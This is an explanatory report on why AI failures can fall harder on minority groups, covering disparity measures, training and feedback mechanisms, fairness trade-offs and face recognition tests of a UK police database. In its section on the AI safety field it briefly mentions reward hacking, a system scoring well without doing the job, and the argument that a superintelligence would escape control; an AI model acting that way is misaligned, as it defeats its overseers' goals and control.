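# Unequal Harm from AI Failures to Minorities, and What It Means for AI Safety Priorities

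## What it means for AI failures to fall hardest on minorities

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems match faces against police photographs, rank patients for extra care, screen benefit claims and answer questions in many languages. All of them sometimes fail, meaning that they produce a wrong or unsafe output or decision. A failure can come from a plain error (the system names the wrong man), a badly chosen goal (it ranks patients by the cost of their care when the hospital wanted to know how ill they were) or a safeguard that does not work (it gives dangerous advice that its makers meant it to withhold). Some of these failures affect members of minority groups more often than other people, or hurt them more. People disagree about what this should mean for AI safety, a field also concerned with human extinction.

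A minority group is one that is small in number or weak in power within the population a system serves, such as an ethnic, linguistic, sexual or religious minority. The United Nations has a narrower working definition. *Education, language and the human rights of minorities* (de Varennes, 2020), by the UN's Special Rapporteur on minority issues, counts any ethnic, religious or linguistic group that makes up less than half the population of a State, and requires neither citizenship nor official recognition for membership. A State's population is often the wrong comparison for AI, because a person can belong to the majority at home and to a small minority among a chatbot's users worldwide. Official recognition still matters in practice, because an unrecognized group may go unlabeled in datasets, and nobody can then work out an error rate for it. Parts of Europe historically denied the Roma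 the status of a national minority because they lacked a territorial homeland, according to *Who are minorities?*, a text from the UN's staff college (UNSSC).

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often fail to separate three claims: that harm rates differ between groups, that the AI system causes the difference, and that safety priorities should change as a result. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises one example, the "distraction argument" that concern with improbable but enormous risks draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that are already happening and that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. The word "disproportionately" is a claim about rates, and the complaint about funding is a claim about priorities. The claim that AI causes the disproportion is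 implicit. A reader could accept that the rates differ and still doubt that AI is the cause or that priorities should change.

To show a disparity, a researcher needs the number of failures in each group and the number of people, searches or applications in which a failure could have happened. Without the second number, a list of victims shows only that failures occur. It also helps to know the kind of disparity. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks gathered from other people's classifications, separates "unequal performance across groups", where accuracy depends on who the person is, from unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. Of the 43 documents behind the first version, 63% covered discrimination and only 20% covered unequal performance.

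Showing that an AI system caused a disparity is harder than showing that the disparity exists. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives the 2005 US death rates from prostate cancer as 54 per 100,000 for black men and 22.7 for white men. If a hospital bought an AI tool for reading scans and then found a similar gap among its patients, the gap alone would not show that the tool caused it. The hospital would have to estimate what would have happened to the same patients under the old procedure, or test the tool on pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's group. An AI system may have widened a gap or narrowed it. For example, a model that errs three times as often on a minority as on the majority may have replaced caseworkers who erred five times as often on the minority, which would mean it narrowed the gap.

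Published attributions can't replace such a comparison, because they record how people write about risk. Slattery and colleagues sorted 777 risks by the cause given in the source documents, which was AI systems for 51% and human decisions for 34%.

The claim about priorities depends on different facts, namely how large the competing risks are, how much a given sum would reduce each, and whether attention to one takes attention away from another. It also depends on a value judgement, because measurement can't settle how much extra weight an injury to a worse-off person deserves. Someone could accept this claim without accepting the other two, for example by thinking that present-day AI harms should get more money even if they fell evenly on everybody.

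### What makes up a group's burden

How much a group suffers depends on how often its members come up against the system, how often the system then errs, how bad an error is, and whether anyone puts it right. As a rough formula:

harm per person = encounters × error rate × severity × share of errors left uncorrected

*AI Harmonics* (2025) defines risk more briefly, as the probability of an error, malfunction or exploit multiplied by its expected impact. That definition is adequate for a single system and a single population. For comparing groups, it is better to include exposure and correction, because a gap in either one multiplies any gap in the error rate.

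People can be harmed by an AI system they have never used, such as police software that searches a database containing their photograph. Error rates differ between groups for reasons that include sparse training data and badly chosen prediction targets. The severity of an error depends on the task and the person's circumstances. For example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) includes a risk assessment template that lists, under race and training data, a higher risk that a model will misread skin cancer as benign. That error does more harm to a patient who cannot easily get a second opinion.

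Accuracy tests don't cover how errors are corrected. The European Union's AI Act will require public bodies and some private firms that deploy high-risk systems to consider this in advance, in a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the assessment must state how long and how often the system will run, whom it is likely to affect, which specific harms threaten them, and what human oversight and complaint mechanisms exist if things go wrong. This list comes close to the formula above.

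People harmed by an AI failure can seldom repair the system themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks over repeated anonymous rounds, where they saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This suggests that redress depends on the willingness of others to provide it. It does not show that minorities have a worse chance of redress, because "the general public" includes both majority and minority groups.

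### Ratio, difference and total

Suppose a system makes one decision about each of 100,000 people. It makes errors about 1% of the 90,000 people in the majority, or 900 people, and 3% of the 10,000 people in the minority, or 300 people. Each minority member is three times as likely to be affected by an error, but three-quarters of the people affected belong to the majority.

A large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk, a pattern epidemiologists call the prevention paradox. For example, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues used 29 years of follow-up on a population sample and concluded that most future dementia will arise among people at normal risk.

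The majority's share of the victims can change, though. Suppose the system judges each minority member twice as often as each majority member, and staff correct half of the errors affecting the majority but only a tenth of those affecting the minority. That leaves 450 uncorrected errors for the majority and 540 for the minority. The minority now suffers most of the lasting harm, and each minority member's risk is nearly eleven times that of a majority member. A laboratory test would still show a threefold gap in error rates.

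In the simple case, the ratio between the error rates is 3, the difference is 2 percentage points, and the total is 1,200 errors. The choice of what to repair matters because different repairs change these figures in different directions.

| Repair | Majority errors | Minority errors | Total | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 3 | 2 points |
| Halve the majority's error rate | 450 | 300 | 750 | 6 | 2.5 points |
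| Bring the minority's rate down to 1% | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Halve both rates | 450 | 150 | 600 | 3 | 1 point |

If the budget covers only one group, a manager who wants to reduce total errors will work on the majority's and prevent 450, while one who wants to reduce the ratio or difference between the groups' error rates will work on the minority's, prevent 200, and end the disparity. Halving both rates prevents the most errors but leaves the ratio unchanged. Letting the majority's error rate rise to 3% would also make the rates equal, but it would cause 1,800 more errors.

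The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or successes. If a system is right for 99% of the majority and 97% of the minority, the minority's error rate is three times the majority's, but the majority's success rate is only 1.02 times the minority's. A vendor could truthfully report just the second ratio, which makes the gap look small.

This also happens with real numbers. Harper and colleagues show that prostate cancer mortality in the United States fell by 36.4% among white men and 30.8% among black men between 1990 and 2005. The ratio of the black rate to the white rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38, while the difference shrank from 42.3 deaths per 100,000 to 31.3. Both figures are correct, so the inequality grew by one measure and shrank by the other. The same can happen when an AI system improves for everyone. If error rates of 1% for one group and 3% for another fall to 0.2% and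 0.8%, the ratio rises from 3 to 4 while the difference falls from 2 percentage points to 0.6.

Harper and colleagues argue that anyone who reports only the ratio implicitly assumes that equality is all that matters. Asada (2010), in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures*, summarizes their advice as using relative measures when inequality is the only concern and absolute measures when the overall level also matters. The overall level does matter for AI failures. The safest practice is to publish each group's error rate and size, from which readers can calculate all three figures.

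Another question is whether a small group should count for less because it is small. Harper and colleagues measured inequality in life expectancy between American counties from around 1970 to around 2000. It grew by 21.2% on an index that gives every county equal weight, but shrank by 10.4% on one that weights counties by population. They make a case for each approach. If equality between racial groups is already a goal, a group's size seems irrelevant. But if individuals are what matter, it is odd to let a resident of a tiny county count hundreds of times more than a resident of Los Angeles.

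Scales for ranking AI risks mostly measure how many people are harmed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* classes a consequential error as "critical" if it affects many individuals and "major" if it affects a few. In the Delphi study, the top severity level for physical harm began at more than a million deaths. The loss of an entire people of 50,000 would not reach that level by deaths alone, although Saeri and colleagues also gave their experts thresholds for intangible harms, such as the loss of rights, which might raise its rating.

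### Existential risk and two research communities

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the fear is that a system far more capable than people could pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and that nobody could stop it. Roytburg and Miller trace the idea to Nick Bostrom, who argued that the possible outcomes, good or bad, are so extreme that the research needed to control such a system must come before the system itself, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that any superintelligence derived from current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Forecasters in one earlier tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Extinction would harm all groups equally, with a ratio of 1 between any two, and would also be the largest harm in total. Much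 of the dispute over priorities is about whether to measure harm by that ratio or by the total.

AI ethics is the research community centred on discrimination and other social harms. It grew out of older work on how algorithms affect society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), it gained momentum once systems in use began to produce visible, documented harms. Two conferences founded in 2018 publish much of its work, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and the other on AI, ethics and society. Its researchers tend to look for the causes of a failure in institutions and history as well as in code, and to ask whose values a system serves. Their remedies therefore include regulation and giving the people affected a say in design.

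AI safety is the community concerned with advanced systems that are misaligned, misused or uncontrollable. "Alignment" means getting a system to act as people intend. Roytburg and Miller describe how an early agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophical worry into engineering problems, such as reward hacking (the system finds a way to score well without doing the job) and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Bo and colleagues recount that critics objected to the field's neglect of outside voices and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems. Official usage is broader still. Saeri and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report series covers threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control.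 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations.

The two communities overlap in subject more than in conversation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found that terms such as disparity, injustice and lack of recourse belonged almost exclusively to the ethics side, and catastrophic risk to the safety side. Both study what happens when a system meets data unlike its training data. Safety researchers ask how far performance drops, and ethics researchers ask for whom. Yet 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. (A language model did the sorting, and a passing citation did not count as engagement.)

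### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show why errors would concentrate in small groups under stated assumptions. Laboratory tests measure error rates under controlled conditions, and experiments that change only the person's group in a case given to a language model isolate the effect of group membership. Records from hospitals, courts and welfare offices are closer to actual harm, but they offer less control over its causes. Case reports show how severe a failure can be but not how common it is. Surveys and counts of research provide evidence about priorities. Evidence gathered directly from the people affected is scarcer than this range of sources might suggest. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts and conducted 17 interviews. Researchers from both technical and social fields agreed that more of this evidence is needed but disagreed about which methods would produce it.

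## Why errors concentrate in small groups

Ordinary ways of building and updating a model can leave a small group with more errors, even if no one intends it. Mathematical work shows when this should happen.

### Training for the average

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it until its average loss over a set of examples is as low as they can get it. Loss measures how wrong an answer is. If every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, the average loss is the error rate. With two groups in the data, it is

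average loss = (share of group 1 × loss in group 1) + (share of group 2 × loss in group 2)

Suppose the majority supplies 90% of the examples and the minority 10%. Model A is wrong on 1% of the majority and 10% of the minority, so its average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Model B is wrong on 2% of each group, so its average is 2%. A developer who trains for the lowest average will end up with A. Over 100,000 decisions, A makes 900 fewer errors than B on the majority and 800 more on the minority, or 100 fewer in total. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) calls this result "representation disparity" and gives the example of speech recognizers that do well overall but badly on minority accents.

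The argument applies only when a model must give up accuracy in one group to gain it in the other. If a third model erred on only 1% of people in each group, it would beat both A and B, and the minority would lose nothing. Trade-offs arise when a model is too small to learn both groups' patterns, or when a cue that works in most cases misleads in the rest. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a set of bird photographs with such a cue. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water and most of the landbirds against land, so a model could do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. A conventionally trained model classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly on average, but only 60% in the group where it did worst.

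Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group training, which minimizes the highest loss of any group instead of the weighted sum. By that standard, model A scores 10% and model B 2%, so B is better. At first the method barely helped on two of their three tasks, because large networks can memorize their training data, and once the loss is near zero in every group, there is nothing left to rebalance. It worked on all three once the researchers prevented memorization by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early.

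| Task | Average accuracy, usual training | Average accuracy, worst-group training | Worst group, usual training | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair color in celebrity portraits | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The method lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. It also requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter and to label every training example by group. This is easy with pictures of birds, but people may have good reasons not to tell a developer their religion or sexuality. A simpler fix, showing the model rare groups as often as common ones, did nearly as well on the two image tasks. On the sentence task, it did worse than ordinary training, even for the group with the lowest accuracy.

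### Too few examples

The memorizing networks had a separate problem. They got at least 99.9% of the training examples in the rarest groups right, so neglect of those groups during training doesn't explain their errors on new examples. They fitted the few examples they had without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

The random error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an estimate from 100 people is ten times as noisy as one from 10,000. In one bird classifier trained by Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1 point lower for the largest. They then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned, so that training would give more weight to small groups. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 84.6%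 to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Small numbers also make a disparity harder to detect. If a system errs on 3% of a minority and an auditor tests 100 members, the auditor could easily find anywhere from zero to six errors. Researchers often leave out very small groups. For example, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) excluded Baltimore neighborhoods where neither Black nor White residents were the largest group, because there were only three.

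### A target that stands in for the real one

More data will not help if the model is trained to predict the wrong thing. A proxy target, such as the cost of care in the earlier hospital example, is a measurable quantity that developers train a system to predict in place of their real goal. This causes problems when the proxy tracks that goal less well in one group than in another.

Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 40% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 12% and 18%. A model that matched the records exactly would rate the second group as one and a half times as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who checked the model against the same records would find nothing wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, raises this as a limitation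 of her own analysis of reoffending scores. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the records miss many offenders. If the chance of getting caught differs between groups, fairness tests based on those records may be misleading.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tried to measure such a gap in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then compared the result with police records. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. They then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm,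 which uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, would have directed targeted policing at Black residents at roughly twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same across racial groups.

The study was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, did not use predictions that PredPol had actually made for a police force. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs at home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written by the study's researchers and published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, answers that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. It adds that burglary reports would have a similar defect if some neighborhoods report more readily than others. That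 seems logically right, but it doesn't show that the distortion is nearly as large for burglary as for drugs.

A poor proxy can also leave a group with too little police attention. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others. In it, districts where victims seldom reported crimes had fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates warranted.

### Feedback

A gap can widen when a system's results shape the data for its next version. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service whose developer retrains it regularly on its current users:

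users next round = users now × fraction who stay + newcomers

The fraction of a group that stays falls as the model's loss on that group rises. A badly served group therefore shrinks and counts for less in the average loss, so the next model serves it worse. This can happen even when the groups start out equal in size. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. Chance fluctuations gave one of them slightly more data, and training then favored it. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the other group.

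Whether this happens depends on how much improving results for one group worsens them for the other, and on how readily dissatisfied users leave. *Fairness Without Demographics* gives an exact condition under which an equal starting point is unstable. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) applies a similar model to lending, where applicants come back only if they get a loan. The loop can't operate in this form on defendants or benefit claimants, who can't opt out.

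Hashimoto and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no group labels. The developer trains the model to perform as well as possible in the worst case over a range of possible user populations. In practice, this means giving extra weight to the examples the model currently gets wrong. The developer only has to guess how small the smallest group is. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, this method improved minority users' satisfaction. But Sagawa and colleagues note that too wide a range prepares the model for populations that will never occur.

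In policing, the loop arises when officers are sent to areas with more recorded crime and then record more crime there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a simple case with one officer and two areas. An urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in the other. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer patrols, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color is added. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the balls in the urn at the start. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

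Calls from residents dampen this effect, because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If calls and patrol discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the area with the lower crime rate 46% of patrols, close to its 48% share of the crime. If calls have a tenth of the weight, the share falls to 38%. The runaway result is therefore a limiting case, and how close a real police force comes to it depends on its mix of calls and patrol discoveries.

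Some field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which used a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a patrol map drawn up by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm used reports of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, for which the theory predicts weaker feedback than for drug arrests. But the comparison cannot reveal a bias common to both kinds of map, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It was also not well suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated over the same months, and any distortion building up in the crime records could have affected both. The R Street Institute,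 a think tank, adds that several researchers on the 2015 study reporting the field trials had a financial stake in PredPol.

### The conflict between fairness criteria

Error rates can still differ between groups for a purely arithmetical reason, even when a developer has a target that measures what it is meant to measure, plenty of data and no feedback loops.

A hypothetical tool flags defendants as likely to reoffend when their score exceeds a threshold. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision (PPV, for positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. In this example, PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

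| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool catches the same proportion of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group 1. The general formula, which Chouldechova gives in a slightly different notation, follows from the same steps. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. Dividing by PPV gives everyone it flags, of whom a fraction 1 − PPV are mistakes. Dividing those mistakes by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend leaves

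FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If the outcome a tool predicts is more common in one group than another, the tool cannot have the same false positive rate, true positive rate and positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the outcome) in both groups, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. This constraint was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for American defendants.

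Chouldechova describes three ways to handle this trade-off. The first is to leave the false positive rates unequal, as in the table. The second is to lower group 1's rate to 17% while keeping precision at 0.6, but then the tool catches only 26% of that group's reoffenders. The third is to let precision differ, for example by using a separate threshold for each group. With a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 17% in both groups, a flag would be right 78% of the time in group 1 and 60% in group 2. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently according to their group. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be the best in at least some cases.

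Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores that needs no threshold. Their three conditions are calibration (of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend), the same average score x for reoffenders in each group, and the same average score y for non-reoffenders in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof holds for any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges.

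The result only partly excuses unequal error rates. It takes the base rates as given, but recorded rates can differ when the true rates do not, as in the earlier example of unequal policing. It also does not justify using an inaccurate tool, because greater accuracy can narrow the gap. If precision and the true positive rate both rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the false positive rates fall from 40% and 17% to 10% and 4%. The ratio between them stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 23 percentage points to 6.

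The arithmetic also leaves open what should happen to people after a flag. Chouldechova considers a rule under which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap between the maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the rates in the table, if a flag adds a year in prison, group 1's non-reoffenders serve an average of 2.7 months more than group 2's. If a flag adds a month, they serve about a week more. A court can therefore reduce the harm by attaching a smaller penalty to a flag, without changing the tool. The formula does not include group size, so this burden falls on whichever group has the higher base rate, whether that group is large or small.

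### Whether larger models narrow the gap

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether these problems fade as models grow. They might, since a larger model has more room to learn every group's patterns.

Some gaps narrow in larger models. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) tested how well language models spot prejudiced text about different kinds of groups. Accuracy was more even across these groups in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than in one with 8 billion. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) gave models the same kind of ticket-buying task in several languages. Differences in performance between languages shrank at the largest sizes in two model families but grew with size in three others.

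Other gaps persist or widen as models grow. In *DialectLLM* (2026), even the largest models leaned towards well-documented dialects of English, and one recognized Canadian English only a third of the time. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when a prompt presents two groups side by side, larger models favor one over the other more strongly. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes a model family whose smallest model protected the groups targeted by harmful requests about equally, mainly because it gave little protection to any of them. Larger models in the family gave more protection overall but spread it less evenly across those groups.

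*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) may help explain the inconsistency. It used pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object usually hint at the right label. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both hints were correct, but at only 0.16 when both were misleading. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy in all the subgroups. These results fit the mechanisms above, because a bigger network can reduce competition for limited capacity but does not add examples of a rare group or correct a bad target.

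Shrinking a model can also harm some groups more than others. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from speech recognizers to make them cheaper to run. Before pruning, the worst-served ethnic group had about twice the error rate of the best-served group at all three model sizes they tested. Removing two layers from the largest model lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, an increase that an engineer checking only the average would have missed. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, while the ratio of their error rates stayed close to 2.

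### Size and direction

From these arguments, we should expect disparities when groups compete for a model's capacity, when examples are scarce, when a proxy fits one group badly, or when results feed back into the data. We cannot tell from the arguments alone how large a disparity will be, because that depends on quantities that must be measured, such as how often residents call the police. Sometimes we cannot even tell which group will fare worse. Native Hawaiians are a tiny part of the American population, yet in Kolluri and colleagues' test the full-sized model had a lower error rate on their speech (13.4%) than on that of white speakers (20.6%).

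Semsar and colleagues also got unexpected results when they simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever recent crime has been densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's method divided police more evenly between Black and White neighborhoods in five of eight settings, although the researchers warn that a longer simulation might reverse this. In some settings that used records of all types of crime, the loop sent a growing share of officers to White neighborhoods.

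## Laboratory tests of face and speech recognition

Laboratory tests can directly measure disparities in face and speech recognition. Testers know who is in each photograph or which words a speaker said, so they can count the errors for each group. But the gap depends heavily on the software's settings, as a 2025 test of a British police system shows.

### How face matching works

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then compares two such lists to score their similarity. Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, submit it as a "probe image". The software compares it with every face in a database and returns the closest matches. Police can also set a threshold, and the software discards candidates who score below it. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, notes that police can adjust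 the threshold to the accuracy they need.

When the suspect's picture is in the database, the rate of correct matches is the share of searches that return it. When the suspect is not in the database, the false positive rate is the share of searches that return at least one person. A higher threshold lowers both rates. With no threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database returns a list of other people.

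### Early tests and current American figures

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. They guessed gender and did not try to identify anyone from a database, so these numbers are not error rates for police face recognition, though people sometimes cite them that way.

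*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested how well 189 algorithms matched faces, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European faces. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the makeup of the training data matters. A few of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap in false positives between groups when searching a database.

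NIST still tests new face recognition software and sorts the results by region of birth, age and sex. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in March 2025 even the best system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, quotes this figure.

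That comparison is between two narrow groups with very different results, so many other pairs of groups will differ by less. A large ratio can also come from very small rates. Suppose software wrongly matches 1 in a million pairs of faces in one group and 358 in a million in another. Both rates are below 0.04%, so the average error rate over all groups would look very low. But a search against a million faces would produce about one false match in the first group and 358 in the second. For this reason, CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) recommends separate error rates for each group.

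### The test of Britain's police database

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody, and police search it by face around 25,000 times a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The searches use software from Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software, and the laboratory published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

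The laboratory used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Some pictures imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The test database held about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and white). To measure correct matches, the laboratory added one picture of each volunteer to the database and searched with the other 3,513. To measure false positives, it searched with all 3,914 pictures and left the volunteer's own picture out of the database.

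When the person was in the database and the laboratory applied no threshold, the software ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches and was almost perfect for every group. The large disparities appeared in searches for people who were not in the database.

| Threshold | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women | Difference | Ratio | Correct matches, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
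| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 points | 5 | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 points | 12 | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | 99 | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 points | – | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | – | 91.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes 86% of the false positives in searches with photographs of Black women, and an even larger share in searches with photographs of white women. As a result, the ratio of the two groups' false positive rates rises from about 5 to about 99, while the difference between them shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10. Someone who looked only at the ratio would wrongly think the higher threshold was much worse for Black women.

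The ratio of 99 is also fragile. The test included 82 white women with about ten photographs each, so a rate of 0.1% is roughly one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. The difference between the two rates is more reliable, though still uncertain. The laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the Black women's rate at 0.80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

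Broad ethnic categories can hide differences between men and women. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but only 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, it was 5.3% for men and 3.0% for women, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false positives, but it missed matches at different rates across groups. It found 97.9% of the Asian people, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people who were in the database. A missed match rarely hurts the person in the probe image, but it can hurt a victim whose attacker the police then fail to identify.

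### From the test to real searches

When police search for a suspect, a false positive directly affects someone whose photograph is already in the database and who looks similar to the unknown person in the probe image. That person may be investigated for a crime in a town they have never visited. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the 9.9% in the table mainly describes searches that bring up other Black women.

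The test pictures were also better than many that police work with. They were in focus, and the people in them appeared large and mostly faced the camera. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner warned that many custody photographs are too poor for effective matching. The National Physical Laboratory says that scores can change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold. The laboratory did not test whether the officers who review the results catch the software's mistakes.

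The false positive rate also depends on the size of the database. The National Physical Laboratory's later *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) assumes that false positives rise in proportion to the number of stored images, as long as the rate is low. The real police database is about a hundred times the size of the one in the Cognitec test, so a false positive rate of 0.01% in that test would become about 1% in police use. The test's 3,914 searches could easily fail to reveal a rate of 0.01%, so the absence of false positives at 0.90 does not rule out a rate of about 1% on the police database.

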